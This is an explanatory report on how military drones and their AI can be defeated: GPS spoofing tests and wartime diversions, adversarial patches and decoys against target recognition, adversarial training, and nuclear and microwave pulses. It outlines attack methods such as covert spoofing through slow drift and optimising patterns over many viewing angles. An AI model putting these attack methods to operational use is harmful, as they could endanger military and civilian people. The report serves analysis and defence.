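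In the best-documented takeover of a drone, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys took control of one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The team had become interested in such attacks when Iran claimed to have captured an American drone by sending it false navigation signals. The US Department of Homeland Security let the team test its equipment outdoors, provided that it brought its own drone to target.

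The target was a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone that police forces used. It cost $80,000, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by the university's wireless research group, WNCG. Its software combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic sensor and motion sensors. The drone hovered about 18 metres above the desert, with the spoofer on a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals took over its receiver at once. The team then made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot made it descend.

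The false GPS signal brought the Hornet Mini down even though the drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height. The software still used the GPS reading of vertical speed to predict the drone's next height, and the false speed was enough to bring it down. A second sensor therefore gives little protection if the software still uses the false signal elsewhere.

According to WNCG, a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone hit the ground, but *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) reports that the navigation errors were unrecoverable and made the drone crash. The team captured the drone several times, so the two accounts may describe different runs.

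The test conditions favoured the attackers, who owned the drone, knew exactly where it was hovering and attacked only civilian signals. Even so, Kerns and colleagues call the control they achieved "rudimentary". Shepard and colleagues explain that making a drone crash is easy, but a spoofer who wants to fly it somewhere has to take over the autopilot's job. The spoofer must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how the autopilot will react and estimate the drone's intended destination. The test proved that an attacker could take over a civilian receiver in flight, but not that anyone could steer a hostile military drone to a chosen landing site.

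Later experiments made parts of the problem easier. UT Austin reported that the same laboratory spoofed a yacht at sea in 2013. The equipment was on board, so the team could easily stay in range and track the yacht's position. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes a signal generator that an operator can control with a joystick as it transmits, making the constant corrections by hand. The researchers tested it on popular DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber, where the drones could not fly out of range.

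In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 academics could build a precise spoofer from scratch with a year's work. The number must be far higher now that programmable radios are cheap and GPS simulation software is freely available, but tracking a fast, distant target is still hard.

### Russian drones over Belarus

The largest body of field evidence concerns Russia's Shahed attack drones in 2024. On one night in early September, Russia launched 78 drones, by the Ukrainian Air Force's count. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine repels Russia's massive nighttime attack involving 78 drones* (2024) reports that air defences shot down 60 of them, 15 vanished from radar over Ukraine, two flew back to Russia and one entered Belarus. Electronic warfare could account for at most 18 of the 78. The Air Force said it "presumably" caused the 15 disappearances, but a drone can also vanish from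 radar by flying low or crashing.

The count of drones entering Belarus comes from the Belarusian Hajun Project, a monitoring group independent of the Ukrainian military. The group told Euronews (2024) that Russian drones began flying into Belarus systematically on 11 July 2024. It counted a record 38 on the night of 24 to 25 November, according to a Euronews video, and 151 in all of November, according to Warrior Maven's *Ukraine Jams, Re-Directs Russian Drone Swarm Attack*. Russia launched 188 drones the following night, and the Ukrainian Air Force said Ukraine shot down 76 of them, according to CUAS Hub's *Ukraine using 'spoofing' technology to divert Russian Shahed Drones into Belarus*.

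These figures show that many drones entered Belarus, but not why. A source close to Ukrainian military intelligence told the French newspaper Le Monde that Ukraine was deliberately sending them there, according to Litnarovych's summary in *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology*. When eight Russian drones crossed into Belarus on the night of 7 September, Online.UA's *8 drones of the Russian Federation "got lost" in Belarus* listed two other possibilities: Russia might have planned the routes, or sanctions might have left it with poor navigation parts.

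An analyst quoted by Warrior Maven argues that spoofing gradually pushes a drone off course instead of turning it around, which is why drones end up in nearby Belarus more often than in Russia. This is plausible for drones flying west across northern Ukraine. But a drift of 1 metre per second would move a drone only 3.6 kilometres in an hour, which is too little to take it to Belarus. The spoofers must have introduced much larger position errors, which a receiver with good checks should have rejected.

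The behaviour of the eight September drones is also ambiguous. Most of them returned to Ukraine. A spoofed drone might do that once it flew out of the spoofer's range and recovered its true position, but so would a drone on a planned detour around Ukrainian air defences. One continued about 200 kilometres into Belarus, almost to Lithuania. A ground transmitter in Ukraine could not have reached it for most of that distance, so spoofing could have started the detour but hardly explains all of it.

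Ukrainian false signals probably diverted a substantial number of Shaheds in late 2024, though the share is unknown, since the increase in drones over Belarus coincided with Ukraine's growing use of spoofing. Stanovych reported Beskrestnov's claim that electronic warfare cannot redirect the drones now attacking Kyiv. If Beskrestnov is right, spoofing may have become much less effective.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

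Ukrainian drones have strayed as well, mostly during attacks on Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 entries into Estonian airspace on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six fell in Estonia, including one that struck a power plant's chimney in March.

The most serious political consequences were in Latvia. On 7 May two drones flew in from Russia and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks but injuring nobody. Latvia's defence minister resigned three days later. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls his statement the strongest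 public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. The statement is still one side's claim, and Ukraine would rather blame Russian interference than its own route planning.

Herem was more cautious. He listed errors in setting the routes, electronic interference and damage from Russian fire as possible causes, and said that the wreckage had not contradicted Ukraine's account that it never planned routes through Estonia. He also pointed out that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 percent crossed the border. So small a share fits accidental side effects of Russian jamming at least as well as a deliberate policy of sending drones into NATO countries. (The true number of crossings may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.)

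Individual flights are also hard to interpret. On 1 September a drone headed for the Estonian city of Narva but turned back towards Russia before reaching the border (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). It may have regained an accurate position fix, or the turn may have been part of its route. On the night of 10 to 11 November at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and the authorities warned residents of Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000, to take shelter. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, add that stray Ukrainian drones have also reached Finland this year. One of the November drones crossed Lithuania and Latvia before it reached Estonia, and Herem said there was no confirmed explanation.

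### Making the signals harder to fake

Military satellite signals use secret codes, so a spoofer without the key cannot forge them convincingly, though it can still jam or rebroadcast them. Some receivers switch to civilian signals when they lose the military ones, and the spoofer can then fake those instead. Cheap drones also tend to use civilian receivers, partly because armies do not want to lose keys when drones crash.

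Authentication offers civilian users some of the same protection. The satellite adds a digital signature that anyone can check but only the operator can produce. Europe's Galileo system has provided this for free since July 2025. The signature covers the message, including the satellite's location and the time, but a receiver calculates distance from when the signal arrives. An attacker can therefore still change the calculated distance by replaying a signed message with a small delay. Shepard and colleagues preferred to put signatures in the ranging code, which is harder to replay. Under the schemes being discussed in 2012, a receiver would have checked each signal only once every five minutes. In that time, a drift of 10 metres per second would move a drone 3 kilometres.

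An antenna with several elements can help against both jamming and spoofing. It can compare the signal at each element and make itself nearly insensitive in the direction of the interference. It can also detect a simple spoofer, because real satellite signals arrive from across the sky while the false ones all come from one place. But an antenna with eight elements can block at most seven directions, so a defender can defeat it by adding transmitters. It is also heavier and more expensive than a plain antenna, which is a drawback on a drone built to be used once.

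A receiver can also watch for a suspicious rise in signal power. Shepard and colleagues write that this will catch a spoofer whose signal is much stronger than the satellites' signals, but usually not one whose signal is only slightly stronger. Software can look for the distortion that appears while the true and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings and hills distort signals in much the same way, especially when the receiver is moving.

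### Navigating without satellites

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which the software uses to calculate how far and in what direction the drone has moved. They receive no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof them by radio. But small errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. If the sensor is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the drone's position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost much more.

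Inertial sensors can also expose spoofing, because a sudden false movement will not match what they measured. A spoofer can avoid this by introducing the false drift slowly. At the same 0.01 metres per second squared, the false velocity reaches 1 metre per second in 100 seconds, and the mismatch looks just like the sensor's ordinary error. The software may then wrongly adjust the inertial readings to agree with the false signal. Kerns and colleagues call this covert spoofing, an attack that tries to escape detection by both the receiver and the software that combines it with other sensors. It requires more precise knowledge of the target than other kinds of spoofing.

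Ukraine's longer-range drones correct the accumulated error by matching camera images to a stored map, and Russia has begun to do the same. In September 2026 a Ukrainian monitoring channel reported such a system on the Geran-5, a jet-powered successor to the Shahed. Ukrainian officials had not yet confirmed it, according to Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that about two weeks later Beskrestnov said both drones had it. The stored images come from Google's maps, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, so Russia does not need its own satellite photographs.

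The method works only where the ground is visible and distinctive. Open water has no features to match. Snow covers roads and field boundaries, fog hides the ground, and a bombed town or a newly harvested field may no longer resemble its picture. Inertial sensors can guide the drone across a gap, but the longer the gap, the harder it is to find the position again. With the sensor in the example above, the software must search a square 36 metres wide after one minute without a match. After ten minutes, or 30 kilometres of fog at 180 kilometres an hour, the square is 3.6 kilometres wide, and one wheat field in it can look much like another. The drone could use satellite navigation to narrow the search, but then a spoofer could mislead it again.

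At night an ordinary camera needs lights on the ground, and lit roads are easy to match to a map. Beskrestnov warned in October that Ukraine may have to turn off the lights on roads and highways if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). A blackout would do nothing against a drone with an infrared camera or one that navigates by variations in the Earth's magnetic field, a method Beskrestnov says Russia is studying.

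## Can its target recognition be fooled?

A drone that has got past the jammers and found its way by camera still has to pick out a target, usually with the same camera. An army can deceive it with paint, plywood and a few heaters, much as armies have long deceived human observers. An attacker can also make a machine learning model give a wrong answer by calculating a change to an image that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have written thousands of papers on these calculated attacks, but nearly all the deception reported from Ukraine uses the older methods.

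### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Suppose a model with weights θ receives an image x whose correct label is y. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training consists of making it small. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes it large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

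The condition at the end keeps the change small. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often defined as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the limit. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, ε might be 4.

Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Take a picture of 100,000 pixels that gives raw scores of 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car. If the attacker can lower the tank score by 0.00002 at each pixel, and gets the direction right every time, the total drop is 2. The tank score falls to 0 and the model now reports a truck, at 58 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would shift the score by only about 0.006. A model can therefore work well on grainy video and still fail on a calculated change that looks like grain. (Real networks are not simple sums, but for small enough changes they behave much like one.)

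MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) explains that an attacker reverses the training calculation to find which way to change each pixel. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the error would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. In 2020 FlightGlobal quoted Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, describing a result from MIT in which some of the best algorithms labelled a picture a pig when anyone would call it an airliner.

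That attack edits the image after the camera has taken it. An enemy soldier has no access to the image file and can change only the scene in front of the lens, unless they interfere with the camera's electronics.

### From pixels to paint

In 2017 researchers introduced the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker sticks on an object or places near it. The patch is limited in area but not in how much it changes the image's brightness. The attacker can use any colours a printer can produce, so patches are usually garish.

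A pattern calculated for one photograph tends to fail in the next, because the camera has moved. Anish Athalye and three colleagues at MIT solved this by optimising for many views at once. A program puts the pattern on a digital model of the object, renders it from a random distance and angle and in random light, measures the loss, and adjusts the pattern to raise it. After many rounds, it has a pattern p that does well on average:

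maximise the average of L(θ, t(x, p), y) over many views t

Here t(x, p) is the picture the camera would record of the patterned object from view t. The team's best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle. MIT Technology Review describes a video in which the software keeps labelling the turtle a rifle as it turns through 360 degrees and upside down. However, the turtle was close to the camera, and the team knew which model it had to fool.

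Averaging over views cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. Suppose a drone's camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,920 pixels wide. At 1 kilometre each pixel covers about 60 centimetres, so an 8-metre truck is 13 pixels long and stripes 30 centimetres wide blur into grey. At 100 metres the truck is 133 pixels long and each stripe is five pixels wide. A pattern meant to work at 1 kilometre would need blocks of colour more than a metre across, and only a few would fit on a truck.

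### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested printed patches outdoors for *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. A photographer flew a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) over a Jeep Wrangler as it drove around a high-desert property. Some flights had patches on the Jeep or on the ground beside its route, and others had none. The researchers then ran three detection models on the video.

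The team gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of all three models. In a digital test, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the real video, they worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet (30 metres), they made two of the models mistake the Jeep for two separate objects. Much above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working. RAND concluded that a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft.

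This was a weak test because the models were poorly suited to it. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. RAND was also considering aircraft at 25,000 feet, whereas a small attack drone flies close enough to its target for the patch to work. By then it is probably too late, because at 100 kilometres an hour the drone covers the last 30 metres in about a second, and it has been tracking the vehicle for much longer.

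RAND also argues that even a patch with a 99 percent success rate would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, the model would still get one frame right every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to plot a track. This assumes that the correct frames are evenly spaced, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The correct detections will then come in clusters with longer gaps between them. A surveillance aircraft can wait out a gap, but a drone in a ten-second dive may not have time.

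### How much the attacker has to know

The Jeep trial was a white-box attack, one made with knowledge of the model's internal workings. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge but can feed the target system inputs and observe its outputs. This requires a working copy, perhaps a captured one, because the attacker can't query an enemy drone in flight. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model, calculate an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target. Researchers call this a transferred attack. It works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns.

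Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a simple model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and attacked it digitally, assuming a different level of knowledge in each of five scenarios.

| What the attacker knows | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and the model's design | 10% |
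| Training data only | 16% |
| The model's design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. When the team blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different cameras, the black-box attack still cut accuracy to 20 percent. RAND recommends that armies keep their weights and training data secret, but secrecy helped little in these tests, since a model that is right 18 percent of the time is about as useless as one that is right 8 percent of the time. RAND cautions that the results might differ for a better model.

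The study's digital attacks succeeded with almost no knowledge of the target model, while its physical attacks failed beyond 30 metres even with full knowledge. The study did not combine the two experiments. An army that wants to hide trucks from an unfamiliar enemy drone needs a pattern that transfers from a substitute model to the real one and still works at the drone's distance.

### Why a dummy needs no model

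Camouflage blends an object into its background, smoke blocks the view, a dummy adds a fake object, and a heater imitates a warm engine. These methods also work on people, whereas calculated patterns exploit a difference between people and software. "What spoofs them is different from what spoofs us," Bruce Draper, who ran a programme on such attacks at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told FlightGlobal.

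The maker of a dummy tank needs to know what a real tank looks like, which is much easier to find out than what is in the enemy's software. A model that recognises real tanks must rely on features such as their outline, size, heat or radar reflection. Any model that relies on those features will mistake a dummy that copies them for a tank. To reject the dummy, the model has to learn how it differs from a real tank, which is hard when the dummy is good because there are few differences to learn.

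Dummies can be useful even if the model recognizes many of them as fake. Suppose 10 real trucks are parked among 30 dummies, and the model flags 90 percent of the real trucks and half of the dummies as targets. It flags 9 real trucks and 15 dummies, so most of the drones sent to attack them are wasted. The developers could make the model stricter, so that it flags only 10 percent of the dummies, but it may then flag only 70 percent of the real trucks. In that case, 7 of its 10 targets are real, but it misses 3 real trucks instead of 1.

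*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the same cost imbalance in the air. Russia mixes its armed Shaheds with unarmed drones made of foam or wood. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a small drone resemble an armed one. This deceives an ordinary radar and its crew rather than a trained model. According to media accounts, decoys have made up about half of some attacks. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. At $500,000 a missile, the defender spends at least $50 for every dollar the attacker spent on the decoy. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which reverses the ratio in the defender's favor, provided it usually hits.

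Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and then founded a company that makes decoys, thinks armies should now aim their deception at automated recognition as well as at enemy commanders. But he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a model trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to recognise it, so a new decoy may work well only at first.

### Stripes, mannequins and plastic tanks

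Russia's striped trucks are the clearest attempt in the war to confuse recognition software. Pro-Russian bloggers began reporting them in late May 2026, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), and one described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) describes photographs showing black-and-white stripes and swirling geometric patterns. Russia had tried something similar before, according to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* (2026), when it covered some of its most valuable aircraft in tyres to confuse missiles that compare their sensor images with a stored image.

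The stripes look like an adversarial patch but probably are not one, since nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone designed them to fool a particular model. They rely on being unfamiliar. Todd Humphreys, who led the spoofing test at White Sands, says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model learned from. His remedy, according to Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), is to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Any one paint scheme would therefore work only for a short time, a view that Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* also reports from AI experts. After retraining, the stripes might even help drones pick out military trucks, because few civilian trucks have them.

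Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely, and that a pilot can easily spot a zebra-striped truck on a brown road. Once the pilot has locked on, the software only has to follow the truck, and bold stripes may make that easier. So the paint makes most sense against drones that search for targets on their own. Neither army seems to have published how often drones hit striped trucks compared with plain ones, which would be the useful figure.

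The evidence on dummies is similar. In November a Telegram channel posted footage of mannequins in military gear at fake Russian air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes the channel's analysts, who thought the mannequins were "likely" meant to counter drones that find targets by themselves. But Ukrainian pilots had also been attacking such teams since spring, so the mannequins could just as well be meant to fool them. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. In December, Ukrainian operators found dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher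 to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*.

Ukraine also uses decoys. *Без права на ошибку* (Kolesnikov, 2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes a screen showing several apparent targets, of which only two are real. The others are heat traps, a plywood and canvas dummy, and false radio emitters. The article says the Russian operator identifies all the decoys, a claim that a government newspaper would want to report. Still, the account shows that Ukrainian crews are imitating the heat and radio signals of equipment as well as its shape.

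These reports show that both armies use a lot of decoys, but not how often a decoy has drawn an AI-guided drone. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can distinguish decoys from real targets. The continued spending on decoys suggests that they work, though perhaps on human pilots rather than on AI.

### Is the flaw inherent?

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that AI models can be fooled because of how they learn. A model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. Because that data is finite, an attacker can always create variations the model wasn't trained on. Developers can't patch this weakness like an ordinary bug, because it doesn't come from a programming mistake.

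Comiter compares fooling target recognition to the Allies' use of inflatable tanks to mislead German reconnaissance before D-Day. German analysts matched shapes and markings, as a model does, and the inflatable tanks had the right ones. Comiter thinks software is easier to fool because a few stray marks, such as tape on a stop sign, may be enough.

The argument makes a good case that errors must exist, and later work supports it. The US standards agency NIST concluded in 2024 that the known defences are incomplete at best, according to Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning*. RAND itself now takes a view close to Comiter's in *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), which traces AI's weaknesses to its dependence on data, statistical learning and internal workings that people cannot easily inspect.

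But these errors are not necessarily easy to exploit, although Comiter says they are. An attacker can invent endless variations, but only some fool the model, fewer keep fooling it as the camera moves, and fewer still fit on a truck. Dakota Digital Academy describes a patterned sweater that hides its wearer from detection software in a controlled setting but is generally ineffective elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the flaw exists but conclude that simpler methods usually cost an enemy less and work better. In one of their tests, voice-recognition software identified 82 percent of speakers correctly. That fell to 70 percent under a calculated attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a slightly lower sampling rate. (The calculated attack was at a disadvantage because it was designed to fool transcription software.) *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply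 Chain Threat Landscape* agrees that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, and adds that breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical. That works only for an attacker with access to those computers, which a truck driver under a drone does not have.

RAND's conclusion is the better guide to calculated patches, but RAND studied only how to hide objects and left decoys for later work. It also assumed that a person would check every detection, which nobody can do for a drone that has lost its link. It dismissed working a pattern into a vehicle's camouflage paint because a calculated pattern would have to be too large. Russian crews have since painted their trucks with stripes, which are cheap and need no calculation. The stripes are probably worth their cost if they work for even a few weeks before the other side retrains its models.

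### Training against the attack

In 2019 DARPA announced a programme called GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, to find defences against such attacks. The most direct one is adversarial training, which Draper, its later manager, described to FlightGlobal as taking "the attack you anticipate" and making it part of training. For each training picture, the program first finds the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture:

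minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Training a model this way takes about eleven times as much computation if the program takes ten steps to find each change. The model is usually somewhat worse on ordinary pictures, and it is prepared only for the kind of change its designers chose, so a model trained to resist faint noise may still fail to recognize a truck painted with stripes.

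RAND's radar experiment shows how well retraining can work against a known trick. It simulated corner reflectors on vehicles. These are cheap metal shapes, about 30 centimetres wide, that appear as bright spots on radar images. The model's score, which combines how well it locates and identifies vehicles, fell from 57 to 32 percent. After retraining on images with reflectors, it rose to 56 percent. But the experiment used only one reflector, always in the centre of the vehicle, and the simulated enemy never tried anything else.

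A real enemy would adapt, so speed matters. RAND estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and sending out a software update takes hours. Repainting a truck takes perhaps an afternoon, but the enemy has to repaint each truck separately, while one update can reach every drone.

RAND's other defences had mixed results. One divided the training data among three models, so that the army could replace a model if the enemy stole its weights. This left each model weaker, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. Scrambling the pixels before the model receives them made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by about 20 percent. A more promising idea is to run the detector on the same image at several sizes, because a patch tends to work at only one. An attack drone gets some of this benefit automatically, since its target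 grows in the picture as it approaches.

Armies could also look for these failures before the enemy finds them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that a system can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale, which requires a prototype demonstration in realistic conditions, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that US Air Force testers attack the AI component itself. DARPA's newer SABER programme aims to build a team that tests battlefield AI systems with physical and electronic attacks, as well as inputs computed to fool the AI.

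### Adding more sensors

A printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect radar. Thermal cameras are the obvious addition for a drone. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the value of stripes painted on a truck depends partly on how the drone combines thermal and ordinary cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

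Whether more sensors make a system harder to fool depends on what its designers have it do when the sensors disagree. Suppose a system has three sensors, and each independently misses a real target 10 percent of the time and accepts a dummy 30 percent of the time.

| The system attacks if | Real targets missed | Dummies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors agree | 27% | 3% |
| At least two agree | 3% | 22% |
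| Any one reports a target | 0.1% | 66% |

If a system identifies a target only when all its sensors agree, it will reject most dummies, but the enemy can hide a real tank by fooling just one sensor. Accepting a match from any one sensor makes hiding harder but lets more dummies through. An army that expects both camouflage and dummies therefore has no setting that is best against both.

The table also assumes that sensors make mistakes independently, but real sensors often fail together. RAND uses the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but two of the three failed to identify a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the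 car's path. RAND recommends software that keeps a continuous record of each object, even when the object's label changes.

A plywood decoy fitted with a heater and some metal foil can fool thermal cameras and radar at the same time. Adding more sensors can help expose it, as can watching longer to see whether it moves. A reconnaissance aircraft can do both, but a small attack drone with a $50 to $100 guidance module usually has one camera and only a few seconds to identify its target.

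## What do electromagnetic pulses and microwave weapons do to it?

A strong enough burst of radio energy can stop a drone even if the drone is immune to jamming and can tell a decoy from a tank. Every wire in the drone picks up the burst, so the attack doesn't depend on jamming a radio link or deceiving a camera. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can create such a burst, called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), over a whole region. A high-power microwave weapon, which is non-nuclear, directs strong microwaves at nearby electronics. Microwave weapons have brought down every drone in several public demonstrations, but the hosts chose the drones and the distances.

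### How the energy gets in

Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat* describes two ways the energy can get in. It can enter through the "front door", a part built to receive radio waves, such as a satellite navigation antenna, or through the "back door", which includes seams, plastic panels and unshielded wires. The article is an opinion piece by David Stoudt, who heads a professional society for directed-energy weapons.

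The chips in a drone run on a few volts, and even a short wire can pick up enough voltage from an electromagnetic pulse to damage them. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, calculate that a field of 50,000 volts per metre puts about 5,000 volts on a wire 10 centimetres long.

The mildest result is an upset, in which the processor reads the surge as a signal, makes an error and recovers. A worse upset freezes the processor until it restarts. Permanent damage means a component has burnt out or works less well than before.

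The pulse itself carries little energy. At its strongest, the standard nuclear pulse in the report by Savage and colleagues delivers 0.115 joules per square metre, so a drone with an area of 0.1 square metres receives about the energy needed to lift a paper clip one metre. But if the pulse opens a normally closed path through a chip, current from the drone's own battery can flow through that path and burn out the chip.

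A restart can be as bad for a quadcopter as a burnt chip. A quadcopter stays level only while its flight controller constantly adjusts the motors, and without that control it falls from 100 metres to the ground in about 4.5 seconds. A fixed-wing drone such as a Shahed may glide through the same interruption and then resume its flight.

### The three parts of a nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes more than about 30 kilometres up sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from the air at altitudes of roughly 20 to 40 kilometres. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and this makes them give off radio waves. The gamma rays and the radio waves travel at the same speed, so each layer of air the gamma rays pass through adds to the radio waves. These waves form E1, the first and fastest part of the electromagnetic pulse.

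The loose electrons also make the air conduct electricity, which limits how strong E1 can become, so a bigger bomb doesn't necessarily produce a stronger E1. Savage and colleagues write that nuclear weapons range from a few kilotons to tens of megatons, but that the peak strength of E1 varies only about tenfold.

Two slower parts of the pulse follow. The strengths in the table are the US Energy Department's estimates for the places worst hit by existing weapons, as reported in EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023). The department doubles them for possible future weapons.

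| Part | Duration | Peak strength | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Billionths of a second | 25,000 volts per metre | Electronics of all sizes |
| E2 | About a thousandth of a second | 50 volts per metre | Equipment on long lines without lightning protection |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | 0.04 volts per metre | Power grids and other very long lines |

The E3 field is harmless to a drone because it puts only about a hundredth of a volt across one 25 centimetres wide. But along a power line 125 kilometres long, the same field adds up to 5,000 volts and drives currents through the grid's large transformers. These currents can overheat the transformers or black out a region.

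E3 therefore matters most to the data centres behind military AI. EPRI warns that it can distort the mains supply enough to disrupt or damage uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that keep servers running during a power cut. Experts disagree about how strong E3 could be. For its later phase, the Energy Department assumes 25 volts per kilometre now and 50 in future. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) recommends that planners in the continental United States assume 85.

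E1 is the part of the pulse that threatens drones. In one example from Savage and colleagues, a weapon explodes 75 kilometres up and exposes everything within about 970 kilometres. If the peak is 50,000 volts per metre, the average over the area is about 6,200, which would still put some 620 volts on a 10-centimetre wire. The pulse crosses the area within a few thousandths of a second. A nuclear EMP could therefore disable every unprotected drone, radio and server in the area almost at once, including those of the army that fired the weapon.

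### Hawaii, 1962

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, an American test on 9 July 1962, in which a 1.4-megaton weapon exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Hawaii was 1,400 kilometres away, near the edge of the exposed area. According to Savage and colleagues, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, some street lights went out while others came on, and a microwave telephone system failed. Boatman (2022), in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, adds that Kauai lost its links to the other Hawaiian islands.

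Engineers later estimated that the failed streetlight circuits could withstand about 14 amps, and calculated that the pulse had driven 140 amps through them. That would easily explain the failures, but one set of street lights is little evidence of what a pulse would do to a country or an army. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight incident?*, a 1989 study for Sandia National Laboratories, Vittitoe called the street lights the most widely quoted case of EMP damage. Predictions at the time ranged from severe destruction to no damage, and Vittitoe wrote that convincing analyses supporting either extreme were rare.

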